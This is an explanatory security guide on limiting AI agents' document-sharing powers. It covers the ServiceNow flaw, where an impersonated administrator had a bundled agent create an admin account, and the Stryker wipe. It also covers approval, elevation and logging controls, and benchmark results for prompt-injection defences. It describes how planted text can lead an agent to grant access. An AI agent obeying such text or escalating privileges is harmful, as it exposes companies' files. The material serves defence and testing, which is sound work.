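A flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle IT requests, shows how an AI agent can give an attacker a privileged user's powers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, states that someone who hadn't signed in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was entitled to do. It lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts in October 2025 and, according to CyberScoop, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

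Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered the flaw. In his account, the service accepted an email address as proof of identity, which bypassed the normal sign-in checks. Impersonation alone did limited harm, because an attacker could send messages as somebody else but didn't receive the replies. It became much more serious when combined with an AI agent that came with the product and could create records of any kind. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator, then had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. ServiceNow removed that agent after his report.

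The official record confirms the impersonation, and the rest of the attack follows from giving an agent the power to change roles. AppOmni does have a reason to stress the danger, since it sells protection for this sort of software. The attacker would have passed a role check, because the system had identified them as someone who was an administrator.

At the invented company, an outsider who impersonated Marta in the same way could still request grants through the agent, but the grants would still be subject to the approver and Marta's rate limit. The outsider couldn't create an administrator through the agent, because the company doesn't give the agent access to any tool that changes roles.

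### The attack on Stryker

In March 2026, attackers used Intune's remote wipe against Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. Companies use this function to erase lost or stolen devices, but it had no effective limit. The attack involved no AI agent, but Intune resembles an agent's gateway in that an administrator's command can affect thousands of people at once.

According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, an unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account. That account had authority over the whole Microsoft environment, and the attackers reportedly used it to send the wipe commands. SOCRadar, a security company, cautions that Stryker hasn't publicly confirmed this sequence. Researchers at Halcyon, another security company,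 also concluded that the attackers would have needed Intune administrator or Global Administrator rights, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

The number of wiped devices is uncertain. Handala, an Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility, said it had wiped 200,000 systems. BleepingComputer's source said almost 80,000 devices were wiped between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC on 11 March. The lower number seems more believable because the group had a reason to exaggerate, but it comes from one anonymous source. Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators said they had found no evidence of that.

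Even the lower figure is more than seven devices a second. The invented company's limit would have allowed 5 + 10 × 3 = 35 wipes in the same three hours, provided it counted devices rather than commands, since one command may cover a whole group. The limit would also have to be one the new Global Administrator could not change. If the reported sequence is right, the attackers had acquired an account that probably could have changed it.

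Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) report that the attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping, and that some patients' procedures had to be rescheduled because personalised implants shipped late. They also report that Stryker's products remained safe to use, and that the company was still restoring its systems on 23 March, twelve days after the attack.

The updates also correct Stryker's early statement, repeated in many news reports, that it had found no malware. Stryker later found that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file couldn't spread. A company that estimates its losses from how quickly it reads its logs should allow for an attacker who hides their activity. In the table above, that could mean using the whole-night row instead of the one-hour row.

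### Requiring a second administrator

A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised organisations to tighten their controls on device-management software. It recommended giving each administrative role only the permissions needed for daily work, limiting which users and devices the role covers, and using phishing-resistant sign-in methods. It also recommended Multi Admin Approval, which requires a second administrator's account to approve sensitive changes.

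CISA wants this approval for changes to roles as well as for device wipes. Otherwise, an attacker with one administrator's account could create another and use it to approve a wipe. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes Microsoft's advice to start with role management, device wipes and script deployment. A script sent to every laptop can do as much harm as a wipe.

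Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* explains that a company writes an access policy specifying what to protect and which group of accounts may approve changes to it. When anyone tries to make a protected change, Intune holds it until a different account approves it. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* adds that the requester must then select "Complete" before Intune makes the change.

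In OpenPort, by contrast, approval makes the gateway run the stored draft. If planted text had triggered the request, having to select "Complete" would give Marta another chance to notice a grant she never requested, provided her agent couldn't do it for her. This step wouldn't help against a thief, who could complete the change from her stolen session.

According to Microsoft, an Intune Administrator can create, change and delete approval policies, although Microsoft recommends a narrower custom role for this. If a single administrator could delete the policy that requires approval for device wipes, an attacker with that account could delete it and then wipe devices. Van der Woude writes in *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* that configuring a policy now also requires a second administrator's approval, which should prevent this.

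Google's office software has a similar protection. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains that a super administrator can turn the feature on or off for the whole organisation. Companies that rely on it should test whether one super administrator can turn it off alone.

The invented company should require a second person to approve every grant and every change to roles, approval rules and rate limits. It has only one organisation owner, but an IT administrator could approve the owner's changes, so that neither account could weaken the checks alone. Changes to the list of approvers must also need a second person's approval. Otherwise the owner could add a new account to the list and use it to approve the next change.

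A second approver helps most when attackers have to take over each account separately. Suppose each of the four administrators has a 2% chance of losing their account to an attacker in a year, and these events are independent. The chance that attackers take over at least one account that year is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. The chance that they take over at least two is about 0.23%, so requiring two accounts makes this kind of attack about 33 times less likely.

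Real takeovers are less independent than that, because an attacker who wants administrator access will probably send the same phishing message to all four people, and malware on a computer that two of them share could steal both sessions. Multi Admin Approval checks whether the two accounts are different, but not whether different people control them. A flaw like ServiceNow's would be even worse if it also affected the approval system, because an outsider could impersonate Marta to make the request and Ines to approve it.

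## Reducing the damage from a compromised role

Requiring approval from a second account makes a single stolen account less useful, but approvers still make mistakes, and an attacker may control both accounts. The company can also limit how long a stolen role remains usable, what an agent may do after reading text from an untrusted source, and how much each bad grant exposes before someone revokes it.

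### Activating the role only when needed

Marta can request grants 168 hours a week, but she needs that ability for perhaps two. Under temporary elevation, she would be eligible for the administrator role but would get it only for a limited time. For each task, she would state what it was and how long it would take, confirm her identity, and hold the role until that time ran out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cites `sudo`, the Unix command that gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights for a specific task, and argues that agents need something similar.

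Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent identity recommends temporary access for agents too. An agent keeps one stable identity but gets extra rights only for a particular workflow, and loses them automatically when the workflow ends. The guidance warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

If Marta activates the role once a week for two hours, it is active 2/168 = 1.2% of the time. A thief who keeps her session for longer has a better chance of catching those two hours. If the thief gets in at a random moment and stays for s hours, the chance is

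chance = min(1, (2 + s) / 168)

| How long the thief keeps the session | Chance of catching an active period |
|---|---|
| A moment | 1.2% |
| 8 hours | 6% |
| 64 hours | 39% |
| A week | 100% |

Even a thief who waits all week gains much less than with a permanent role. Marta's limit allows 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 requests in two hours, and approvers who wrongly accept one in ten would grant 2.5 of them on average. With a permanent role, the limit would allow 1,685 requests in a week, and approvers would grant about 168.

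However, Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that where activation rules are weak, an intruder who holds an administrator's session can activate the role without waiting for the administrator to do so, or use it once the administrator has activated it. Both are possible because, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, the product may not ask for a second sign-in factor if the user has already given one in that session, and an active role also works from the user's other sessions and devices.

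The company should therefore require a fresh passkey tap and another person's approval for each activation, and have the gateway accept the role only from the session that activated it. For the most powerful roles, Compass Security also recommends limiting each activation to a maximum of two to four hours. For lesser roles that people use every day, it suggests activations of 10 to 12 hours that need no approval, to avoid tiring approvers. Those roles would then stay active for the whole working day, so the time limit would protect only nights and weekends.

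Malware on Marta's laptop could still act inside the right session, so the activation should also be limited to her task. If she activates the role for a folder of 200 supplier contracts, a thief can request only those 200 files instead of 399,000. The gateway has to enforce this limit, because a written reason doesn't restrict what the role can access. Microsoft's product, for example, can require a support ticket number but doesn't check it against any ticketing system.

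An approver may answer after Marta's two hours are over. The gateway should still run the grant if her role was active when she asked and nobody has suspended her since. Otherwise, administrators would activate the role for far longer than they needed in case approval came late.

The agent must not be able to activate the role, or planted text could make it activate the role and then request the grant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for explicit reauthorisation of any action outside the current task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a looser approach, in which the agent starts with little authority, sees the downside of each extra right, and may acquire more within limits set by its owner. This could suit an agent that discovers halfway through a task which ordinary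 files it needs. But planted text could also influence which rights the agent acquires, so those limits should exclude the right to grant access.

Software can also choose permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions, weighting the riskier ones more heavily. Limits by role removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding a small text classifier that read the task description raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, more than twice the rate Noyan had set in advance as acceptable, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly withheld permissions. Noyan also acknowledges that an attacker could tamper with the task description or wait for a task from a highly privileged user.

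Temporary elevation helps most against a thief who has a session for one night, and against planted text that reaches Marta's agent while her role is inactive. It helps less against a dishonest Marta, who can name a plausible task to activate the role. Document owners keep a permanent right to share their own files, so a thief with Priya's session can share hers without waiting for elevation.

The role that edits the rules should also need approval to activate. Tenable's configuration check *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* recommends this for the Microsoft role that assigns all the others. SpecterOps points out that an attacker who controls an approver's account can approve the activation, so approvers' accounts need protection too.

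### Blocking grants after the agent reads outside text

While Marta's role is active, planted text can still get her agent to request a grant. The gateway can prevent this by tracking what the agent has read.

SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues that labels tools in advance, records each run as a graph. An arrow joins two points whenever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. If Marta asks for a summary of the supplier's proposal and the planted text triggers a grant, the path is:

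```
Marta → agent → file reader → agent → grant_document_access
```

Before the last call runs, SEAgent compares the path with its policies. Each policy specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. If no policy matches, the call runs. If the file reader's label marks its results as unfiltered outside text, SEAgent denies the grant. SEAgent labels tools, not individual files, so the company would have to give the file reader this label even though most files come from colleagues.

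With a single agent, the graph works much like a flag that stays set once the agent has read outside text. It is more useful with several agents, because it shows whether the agent that read the text has since sent a message to the agent making the tool call.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each user request. Otherwise, one web search could block grants all day. Clearing only the graph would be dangerous, because an instruction to grant access at the next request could stay in the context with no record of where it came from. A separate memory stores earlier messages and results, and retrieving one also restores its connections in the graph.

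Besides AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. They planted instructions in tool results and in databases that the agent searched. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks in a category succeeded, but none did with SEAgent. They had only a case study for attacks that pass from one agent to another.

The memory makes ordinary work slower and sometimes less accurate. In tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct calls fell from 74.39% to 50%, and the average time rose from 1.83 to 5.62 seconds. Across all tasks, the share of correct calls fell by less than five percentage points.

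*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a way to keep outside text away from the agent with powerful rights. The work is split between a trusted agent, which can use every tool, and an untrusted agent with few or no rights. When a tool returns untrusted text, the trusted agent receives only a reference such as `#DATA0`. If it needs a detail from the text, it has the untrusted agent extract it and receives another reference.

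Suppose Marta asks the agent to share the contract with the auditor whose ID is in a recent email. The trusted agent can pass the grant tool a reference to the ID without reading the ID itself. Before the call runs, software replaces the reference with the real ID and alerts Marta, showing her the ID, the email it came from and the tool that will receive it. The alert gives Marta a chance to catch attacks that contain no instructions, such as an email with the wrong ID. She also gets an alert if the trusted agent needs to read outside text and follow it as instructions.

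Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity with four models from 2024. They used a version of AgentDojo with added attacks based on false information, and a set of file tasks in which the attacker controlled a shared folder. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and in at least 94% of the file tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, no attack succeeded against any model.

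That zero overstates the protection, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the user got an alert, even though the user might approve the call. An agent that asked before every tool call also scored zero by that measure. The improvement is that the user sees fewer alerts, 1.49 per AgentDojo task instead of 4.11. But judging by Anthropic's test of permission prompts, many users would still approve the bad call.

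The system also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, about 62% compared with 81%, and took 63% longer. On the file tasks, it took more than three times as long. In most of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined, the trusted agent had misused the references, so newer models might do better.

The company's grants already need Marta's confirmation and an approver, so another alert would add little. The gateway should instead refuse any grant from a run that has read outside text, and prompt Marta to start a new run. If this affected a quarter of the company's 40 daily grants, people would start ten extra runs a day. If Marta needs an auditor's ID that is in an email, she can pick the auditor from the company directory herself.

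This is the best protection against planted text, including text that reaches 300 employees at once. It does not protect against a stolen session or a dishonest administrator, because both systems trust what the user types. It also fails if somebody wrongly marks a source as trusted. Both systems let users make permanent exceptions, and the company should switch these off for this tool.

### Making each grant narrow and temporary

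Some bad grants will get through anyway, so the company should limit what each one allows. It makes 40 grants a day, or 9,200 in a year of 230 working days. If none expired, all 9,200 would still be open at the end of the year. The number open at any time is roughly the yearly rate multiplied by how long each grant lasts:

open grants = 9,200 × days each grant lasts / 365

With the agent's maximum of 30 days, about 756 grants would be open at once. A default of seven days, which the requester could extend up to the maximum, would reduce this to about 176. A dishonest Marta might get 46 improper grants in a year, and a 30-day limit would leave about four of them open at once.

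The document system should check the expiry date whenever somebody opens a file. Access then ends on that date even if the agent's nightly job to clean up old entries fails or someone who has stolen the agent's credential stops it.

Expiry protects information that someone adds to a file after the grant ends. It doesn't protect anything the recipient copied on the first day.

By default, the company should also refuse to grant access to recipients outside its own domain. Ji and colleagues suggest a similar rule for email, checking that an address belongs to a trusted domain before a tool runs. A short list of exceptions would include the audit firm's domain, and adding another domain should require a second person's approval. This rule stops planted text from getting access for a stranger's address, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked an account at the audit firm. An attacker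 using Marta's session could also get around it by granting access to Marta, so the gateway should refuse grants to the requester's own account.

Finally, recipients shouldn't be able to pass their access on. If each could share with three others, one grant could reach 39 more people in three rounds (3 + 9 + 27), but the gateway would count only the original grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends that agents pass on narrower permissions when they delegate part of a task. Even with resharing blocked, a recipient can still download the file and email it to someone.

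These limits apply whether the misuse comes from a stolen session, planted text or a dishonest administrator. They don't restrict the account that edits the rules, since it can be used to raise the maximum or add a domain.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

A company has to find a bad grant before it can reverse it. Microsoft recommends logging the agent, its role and permissions, the person it acted for, what it did and to which resource, and a shared identifier that links entries across systems. It warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless in an investigation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also recommends logging the tool call's arguments and evidence of where the content that led to the call came from.

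At the company, the entry for Marta's grant might look like this:

```
requester:   marta, session 5520
activation:  act-318, supplier contracts, 09:55 to 11:55
agent:       office-agent, run 9921
call:        grant_document_access, contract-4471 version 7,
             auditor-12, read, until Friday 18:00
origin:      document from Marta's message,
             recipient from company directory
approver:    priya, 10:40, draft 7c1e94
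change:      permission 88213, made 10:41
before:      no access
```

The last two fields are easy to forget. The company needs the permission number to identify which entry to remove, and the earlier state to know what to restore. If the auditor already had read access and a bad grant raised it to edit access, removing the entry would cut off legitimate work.

Some patterns should alert a person immediately.

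| Pattern | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| An administrator activates the role at 2:00 or from an unfamiliar device | Someone stole a session |
| Several people's agents request access for the same unfamiliar recipient | They all opened the same planted text |
| The agent's credential makes grant calls with no named requester | The credential leaked |
| A permission changes with no matching entry at the gateway | Someone bypassed the gateway |
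| Someone changes an approver, a role or a limit | An attacker is removing the checks |

A dishonest administrator may not trigger any of these. The company could catch one by telling owners whenever an administrator shares their files. Administrators make 16 grants a day, or 3,680 a year, so each of the 2,000 owners would get fewer than two notices a year. If one owner in five noticed and reported an improper grant, Marta would make, on average, about five before the first report. At 46 a year, that would take about five weeks.

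### Suspending the role and reversing its grants

Once an alarm looks real, the company should act in this order:

1. **Suspend the role.** Someone other than Marta blocks her from activating it and stops her agents from requesting grants.
2. **Cancel her sessions and tokens.** The gateway has to check for cancelled tokens on every call, because a signed token can otherwise keep working until it expires.
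3. **Cancel what is waiting.** This includes drafts, unused permits, approvals she gave to other people, and any activation scheduled for later, which Microsoft's product allows.
4. **Find every change.** The search should cover her requests and approvals, changes she made by hand, and any accounts or groups she created.
5. **Reverse the grants.** The document system restores each earlier state, and someone then tests what the recipient can open.

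Reversing the grants first would give the thief time to make new ones. In the earlier estimate, with 50 files per grant, each hour's delay exposes another 50 files on average. Microsoft recommends practising these steps in advance, because a shutdown helps only if it invalidates the credentials and tokens.

If the log is complete, it is safer to reverse only the grants linked to Marta's account than to restore all permissions to how they were at 22:00, before the attack began. Restoring everything takes less care, but it would also undo everyone else's legitimate changes since then and could reopen access that a document owner had just removed.

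Reversing the grant doesn't retrieve copies of the files, and anyone who read them still knows what was in them. If an agent opened a file for the recipient, parts of it may remain in a summary, an email or the agent's memory. The company can check the document system's log to see which files the recipient opened, which may be far fewer than the grant exposed. It should replace any passwords in those files and treat the salary data as disclosed.

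Detection and recovery help with every kind of compromise, but they help least when the compromised account can edit the log or block the people responding to the attack. The company therefore needs somebody outside the IT team who can suspend an administrator, and a log that no administrator can change.

### Emergency accounts

Temporary elevation and approval can lock everybody out. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts describes a case where every senior administrator has to activate their role, activation needs approval, and nobody has named an approver. The product then falls back on administrators whose roles are already active, but there aren't any, so nobody can approve the first activation. A phone outage that stops everyone from signing in could have the same effect.

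Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, each with a permanently active top-level role. They should use a different strong sign-in method from the ordinary accounts and be exempt from policies that could block them. Organizations should keep the credentials in separate fireproof safes, send an alert at every sign-in, review each use afterwards, and test the accounts at least every 90 days.

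Such an account brings back much of the risk that the other measures reduce. Its privileges are always active and need no approval, so anyone who steals its credential could rewrite the rules. An alert may also come too late to stop an attack as fast as the one on Stryker.

The company can limit the risk by using these accounts only to restore administrators, approvers and sign-in. They shouldn't appear on the list of people who may call `grant_document_access`, and no agent should be able to use them. Someone using such an account could still add an administrator, but that would trigger an alarm, and the new administrator's grants would still need approval and count toward the rate limits. Opening each safe should take two people, so a dishonest administrator can't do it alone.

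Shared emergency accounts also hide who used them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Enterprise users*, a government design guide, allows them as an exception to its rule against user accounts with shared passwords, but says organisations should monitor and audit them closely. Microsoft also offers the option of giving each administrator a separate emergency account. That suits this company better because the log would show whose account made the change, although four emergency accounts give an attacker more credentials to steal than two.

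## Testing whether the restrictions work

A mistake in one of the company's rules could go unnoticed for months, because employees rarely attempt a grant that the rules forbid. An auditor has to attempt such grants deliberately, on a copy of the gateway and document system with the real rules but dummy files. The test plan below assumes the company has adopted the temporary administrator role, the list of approved outside domains, and the limit of 50 documents. For the matrix, the auditor sends calls straight to the gateway instead of asking a model to produce them, so anyone can repeat the test exactly.

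### A matrix of requests

Each test combines one choice from each of these lists:

- **Requester:** Priya, Marta with her administrator role active, Marta with it inactive, the organisation owner, or Jonas.
- **Document:** the supplier contract, a budget in the board's folder, or a folder of 3,000 files. Priya owns all three.
- **Recipient:** a colleague, the auditor, a stranger outside the company, or the requester's own account.
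- **Approval:** none, the requester's own, one from somebody with no authority over this request, or one from the right approver.

That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 240 cells. Every request is for read access until Friday.

| Requester | Contract, to a colleague or the auditor | Contract, to a stranger or the requester | Board budget or large folder, to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, document owner | Runs with the right approval, otherwise waits | Refused | Refused |
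| Marta, role active | Runs with the right approval, otherwise waits | Refused | Refused |
| Marta, role inactive | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Organisation owner | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Jonas, employee | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Four cells should run, 12 should wait for approval, and the gateway should refuse the other 224. The gateway would never send Jonas's request to an approver, so the tester has to write the approval record directly into the test system to check that an approval can't make up for a missing role.

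Most of these cells are poor tests on their own. If Jonas tries to share the board budget with a stranger, the request breaks three rules, so the gateway would still refuse it if two of the three checks weren't working. Only 30 cells break exactly one rule. An auditor who is short of time should run those 30 and the four that should succeed.

The tester should compare the document system's permissions before and after each call, because the gateway's reply could be wrong. The reason for each refusal also matters, because if Jonas's test login had expired, all 48 of his cells would appear to pass without the gateway checking his role. The tester should expect the reason to be the first check that failed. Refused requests should also leave no draft behind, as Zhu and colleagues require.

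### Cases that depend on timing

The matrix can't detect faults that appear only when something changes during a request or when several requests arrive together. Those need separate tests.

| Case | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed argument | Gets approval for auditor 12, then sends the call with auditor 21 | Auditor 21 gets no access |
| Reused approval | Runs an approved grant, removes the access, then sends the same call and permit again | The access stays removed |
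| Role removed mid-task | Lets Marta's agent load its tools, removes her role, then sends a grant | Refused, although the tool is still on the agent's list |
| Role removed during the wait | Submits Marta's request, removes her role, then has Priya approve it | No grant |
| Parallel calls at the limit | Leaves Marta one credit and sends 20 approved grants at the same moment | Exactly one runs |
| Unavailable policy server | Disconnects the server that stores the gateway's rules, then sends a valid grant | Refused, with a code that identifies an outage |

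In the reused-approval test, the tester has to remove the auditor's access to the contract before reusing the approval. Otherwise a second grant would change nothing, and nobody could tell whether it had run. The gateway may repeat its original success message without granting access again, so the tester needs to check whether the auditor can open the contract.

The parallel-call test needs many repetitions, because a fault may appear only when two calls arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. The tester should also try a very slow connection to the policy server, because programmers often handle a server that is down but forget one that never answers.

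The tester should also let Marta's role expire while a request is waiting and check that the grant still runs. A tester who checked only the removal cases might pass a gateway that wrongly cancels every request that outlasts a role's activation.

### What to measure

The company should report four measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | Share of forbidden calls that changed a permission |
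| Legitimate calls refused | Share of legitimate calls that never took effect |
| Approval delay | Time from submission to decision, as a median and a 95th percentile |
| Time to revoke | Time from the order to suspend an account until its last successful call |

A call is forbidden if it breaks a rule or if the requester never asked for it. The definition needs the second condition because a grant triggered by planted text may comply with every rule.

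A gateway that refused every call would be useless, but it would score perfectly on the first measure because it would execute no forbidden calls. It would also give the expected result in 224 of the 240 cells, or 93%. The static block in NetInjectBench had this problem on a smaller scale, since it also stopped every approved change.

The four successful cells in the matrix are too few to estimate how often the gateway refuses legitimate work. The tester could replay 300 past grants confirmed as legitimate, about seven and a half days' worth, against the test copy. If the gateway executed no forbidden calls but refused 60 of the 300 grants, the restrictions would be blocking about eight legitimate grants a day.

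An approval that never arrives has the same effect as a refusal, so the company should count it as one. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends escalating requests that reviewers don't answer in time, so that a missing reply doesn't block a legitimate action. The test should include an approver who ignores a request. The median approval time alone would hide late or missing approvals, since nearly half of all requests could wait until evening without changing it.

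To measure time to revoke, the tester sends a harmless call every second from Marta's account while somebody else suspends it. This tests the first two recovery steps, suspending the role and cancelling sessions. Revocation should take only seconds, because a thief with a full bucket and approved requests waiting could use all five credits almost at once. The tester should separately time how long a recipient can keep opening a file after someone removes the grant.

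The company can test the approvers' judgement, which these calls don't cover, by occasionally putting a bad request for a dummy file in the real queue, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. One such request a week for each of the four administrators would produce about 200 results a year, enough to check whether the assumed error rate of one in ten is roughly right.

### What 300 clean tests support

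Suppose the tester also tries 300 forbidden calls, drawn at random from a large collection of planted-text attacks, and none takes effect. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

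For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular bad reaction. A quick approximation is 3/n.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a gateway fails 1% of the time, a thief who makes 85 independent attempts overnight has a 57% chance of at least one success. So 300 clean tests can't rule out a gateway that would probably let such a thief through.

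The bound also requires independent tests. If the tester sent one attack 300 times with different file names, the same line of code might determine every result, and all 300 would be little better evidence than a single test. The formula doesn't apply to the matrix's 240 cells, because they cover chosen combinations and aren't a random sample.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends trusting a report of no harm only after asking how thoroughly researchers looked for it. A test of these restrictions that counted only grants recorded by the gateway would miss a permission that someone changed directly in the document system.

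Results from even a properly random sample apply only to attacks like those in the collection, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose the gateway mishandles one unusual file name, which appears in one attack in a thousand. A set of 300 random tests would have a 74% chance of missing the flaw, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

The company therefore also needs a red team of people who know the rules, see each refusal and try to get around it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* places such continuous testing at the highest of its five maturity levels. The red team's report should state how long the team tried and what access it had, since failing to find a way in after an afternoon is much weaker evidence than failing after a month. The company should add every successful attack to its permanent set of tests.

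### Pairing attacks with clean tasks

A random collection of attacks still needs legitimate tasks for comparison. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) pairs every attacked task with a clean version that has the same user request and permitted content but not the planted content. Its three kinds of attack add an instruction to a document, a different customer's secret to the search results, or the name of a forbidden tool to a tool's output.

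For each kind, they wrote eight attacked tasks and eight clean ones and ran them with six defences on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. That made 576 runs. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = violation rate on attacked tasks − violation rate on clean tasks

The subtraction removes violations that the model would have committed anyway. The model committed none on the clean tasks, so the subtraction did not change the result. The clean tasks also show how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness, because an agent that refuses everything does badly on them.

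| Defence | Violations on attacked tasks | Usefulness on clean tasks, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.361 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 43.8% | 0.335 |
| Pattern filter | 4.2% | 0.361 |
| Combined defences | 0.0% | 0.335 |

The combined defences prevented every violation and reduced usefulness only slightly. But the measure of usefulness is rough. It is the share of expected words that appear in the answer, with a penalty for refusing, and the models scored poorly on it even without a defence.

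Averaging the three kinds of attack hides the fact that one of them, an instruction planted in a document, never worked on the undefended models. A zero in that category is therefore no evidence that a defence helped. The forbidden-tool attack worked in 93.8% of undefended runs and in none once software removed the tool's name from the text, which is much better evidence. The company should first run each attack on the test copy with the checks switched off, and count only the attacks that succeed there.

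Alpay and Alpay also recorded whether a defence had removed the secret or forbidden tool name before the model read the text. This distinguishes defences that remove the danger from cases where the model happened to resist it, since another model might not.

Alpay and Alpay fixed the attacks in advance and excluded attackers who adapt over several turns or disguise their text, so the results don't show whether someone could study the pattern filter and reword an attack to get past it. The scoring looked for exact marker strings, so it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased. It also counted actions the model proposed, without running any tools. The combined defences faced only 48 attacked runs, with no failures. Even if those runs had been independent, that result would give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

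### What OpenPort's tests leave out

The company could start from existing tests. The conformance test that Zhu and colleagues publish for OpenPort sends requests to a gateway from outside and checks the replies. It needs no access to the database, so an auditor can run it on a live system with only an address and a token. Because OpenPort turns changes into drafts by default, the test can submit a high-risk request without changing anything.

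At version 0.1.0, the conformance test checked that six required addresses existed, that replies had a standard format, that a preflight request for a high-risk tool worked, and that drafts could be retrieved. The gateway passed all the separate negative tests, which attempted things it should refuse, such as reading another customer's records, connecting from a disallowed network address, or using a revoked key.

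Several of the company's timing cases have no equivalent among the published results.

| The company's case | Closest OpenPort test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Changed argument | Preflight produces a hash | Whether the gateway refuses a hash that doesn't match |
| Reused approval | None, planned for later | Whether a repeated request has a second effect |
| Role removed mid-task | A revoked key stops working at once | A change to a person's role in the staff directory |
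| Parallel calls at the limit | The limiter works by itself | Whether a refused request leaves a draft, and what happens with several servers |
| Unavailable policy server | None listed | Whether the gateway refuses calls during the outage |

Zhu and colleagues also plan to test further whether every allowed, refused or failed request reaches the log. By default, their sample software keeps keys, drafts and logs in memory, so the auditor should restart the company's gateway and check that all three are still there.

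Zhu and colleagues propose separate sets of OpenPort tests for basic behaviour, authorisation, changes, abuse and administration, but the sample code includes only a minimal version of the basic set. A claim that a product "passes OpenPort" therefore means little unless the vendor says which version and which set of tests it passed.

### Running rules in log-only mode

Tests on a copy can miss legitimate work that nobody thought to include. AWS's agent gateway addresses this with a log-only mode that evaluates rules against real requests and records the results without enforcing them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends using this mode before enforcement to avoid unintended refusals.

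AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two `LOG_ONLY` settings. One applies to the whole policy engine and stops the gateway from enforcing any rules. The other applies to a single rule and leaves the rest in force. The company should use the single-rule setting for `grant_document_access`, because with the whole engine in log-only mode, planted text could make the agent grant real access, and the log would only record that the rules should have stopped it.

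The logs contain three useful counts for a rule in log-only mode.

| Count | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `LogOnlyMatches`, requests the rule matched | If it stays at zero, the rule may name the wrong tool |
| `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, requests whose result would have changed | A legitimate grant here means the rule is too strict |
| `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, requests the engine didn't fully evaluate | If it is often above zero, the other counts may be too low |

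According to AWS, if the count of flips stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. A zero count suggests that legitimate work can continue, but it doesn't show that the rule stops attacks, since none may have occurred during the trial. At the company's rate of 40 grants a day, two working weeks would produce 400. If none flipped, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful refusals would be about 0.75%, or roughly one every three or four days. The trial should also include an onboarding Monday, when a strict rule is most likely to cause trouble.

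Flip counts can be misleading when the company tries two rules at once, because the engine compares each log-only rule with the active rules but not with the other log-only rules. Suppose one log-only rule permits sharing with the audit firm, another forbids grants longer than 30 days, and no active rule permits a 60-day grant to the firm. The gateway refuses that grant by default, but it is logged as one the permitting rule would allow. If the company activated both rules, the gateway would still refuse the grant, because a forbidding rule overrides a permitting one.

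AWS says that switching a rule from log-only to active takes effect within a few seconds, so the tester should wait before checking it. The company can also switch a new rule back to log-only if it blocks real work. But anyone who can do this can turn off a protection without deleting it, so the company should require a second person's approval. The auditor should test this requirement by trying to make the change from Marta's account alone.

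### Accepting the system and testing it again

The company could accept the system when it meets these conditions:

- All 240 cells give the expected result, and each refusal has the expected reason.
- Every timing case passes, with 100 repetitions of the parallel calls.
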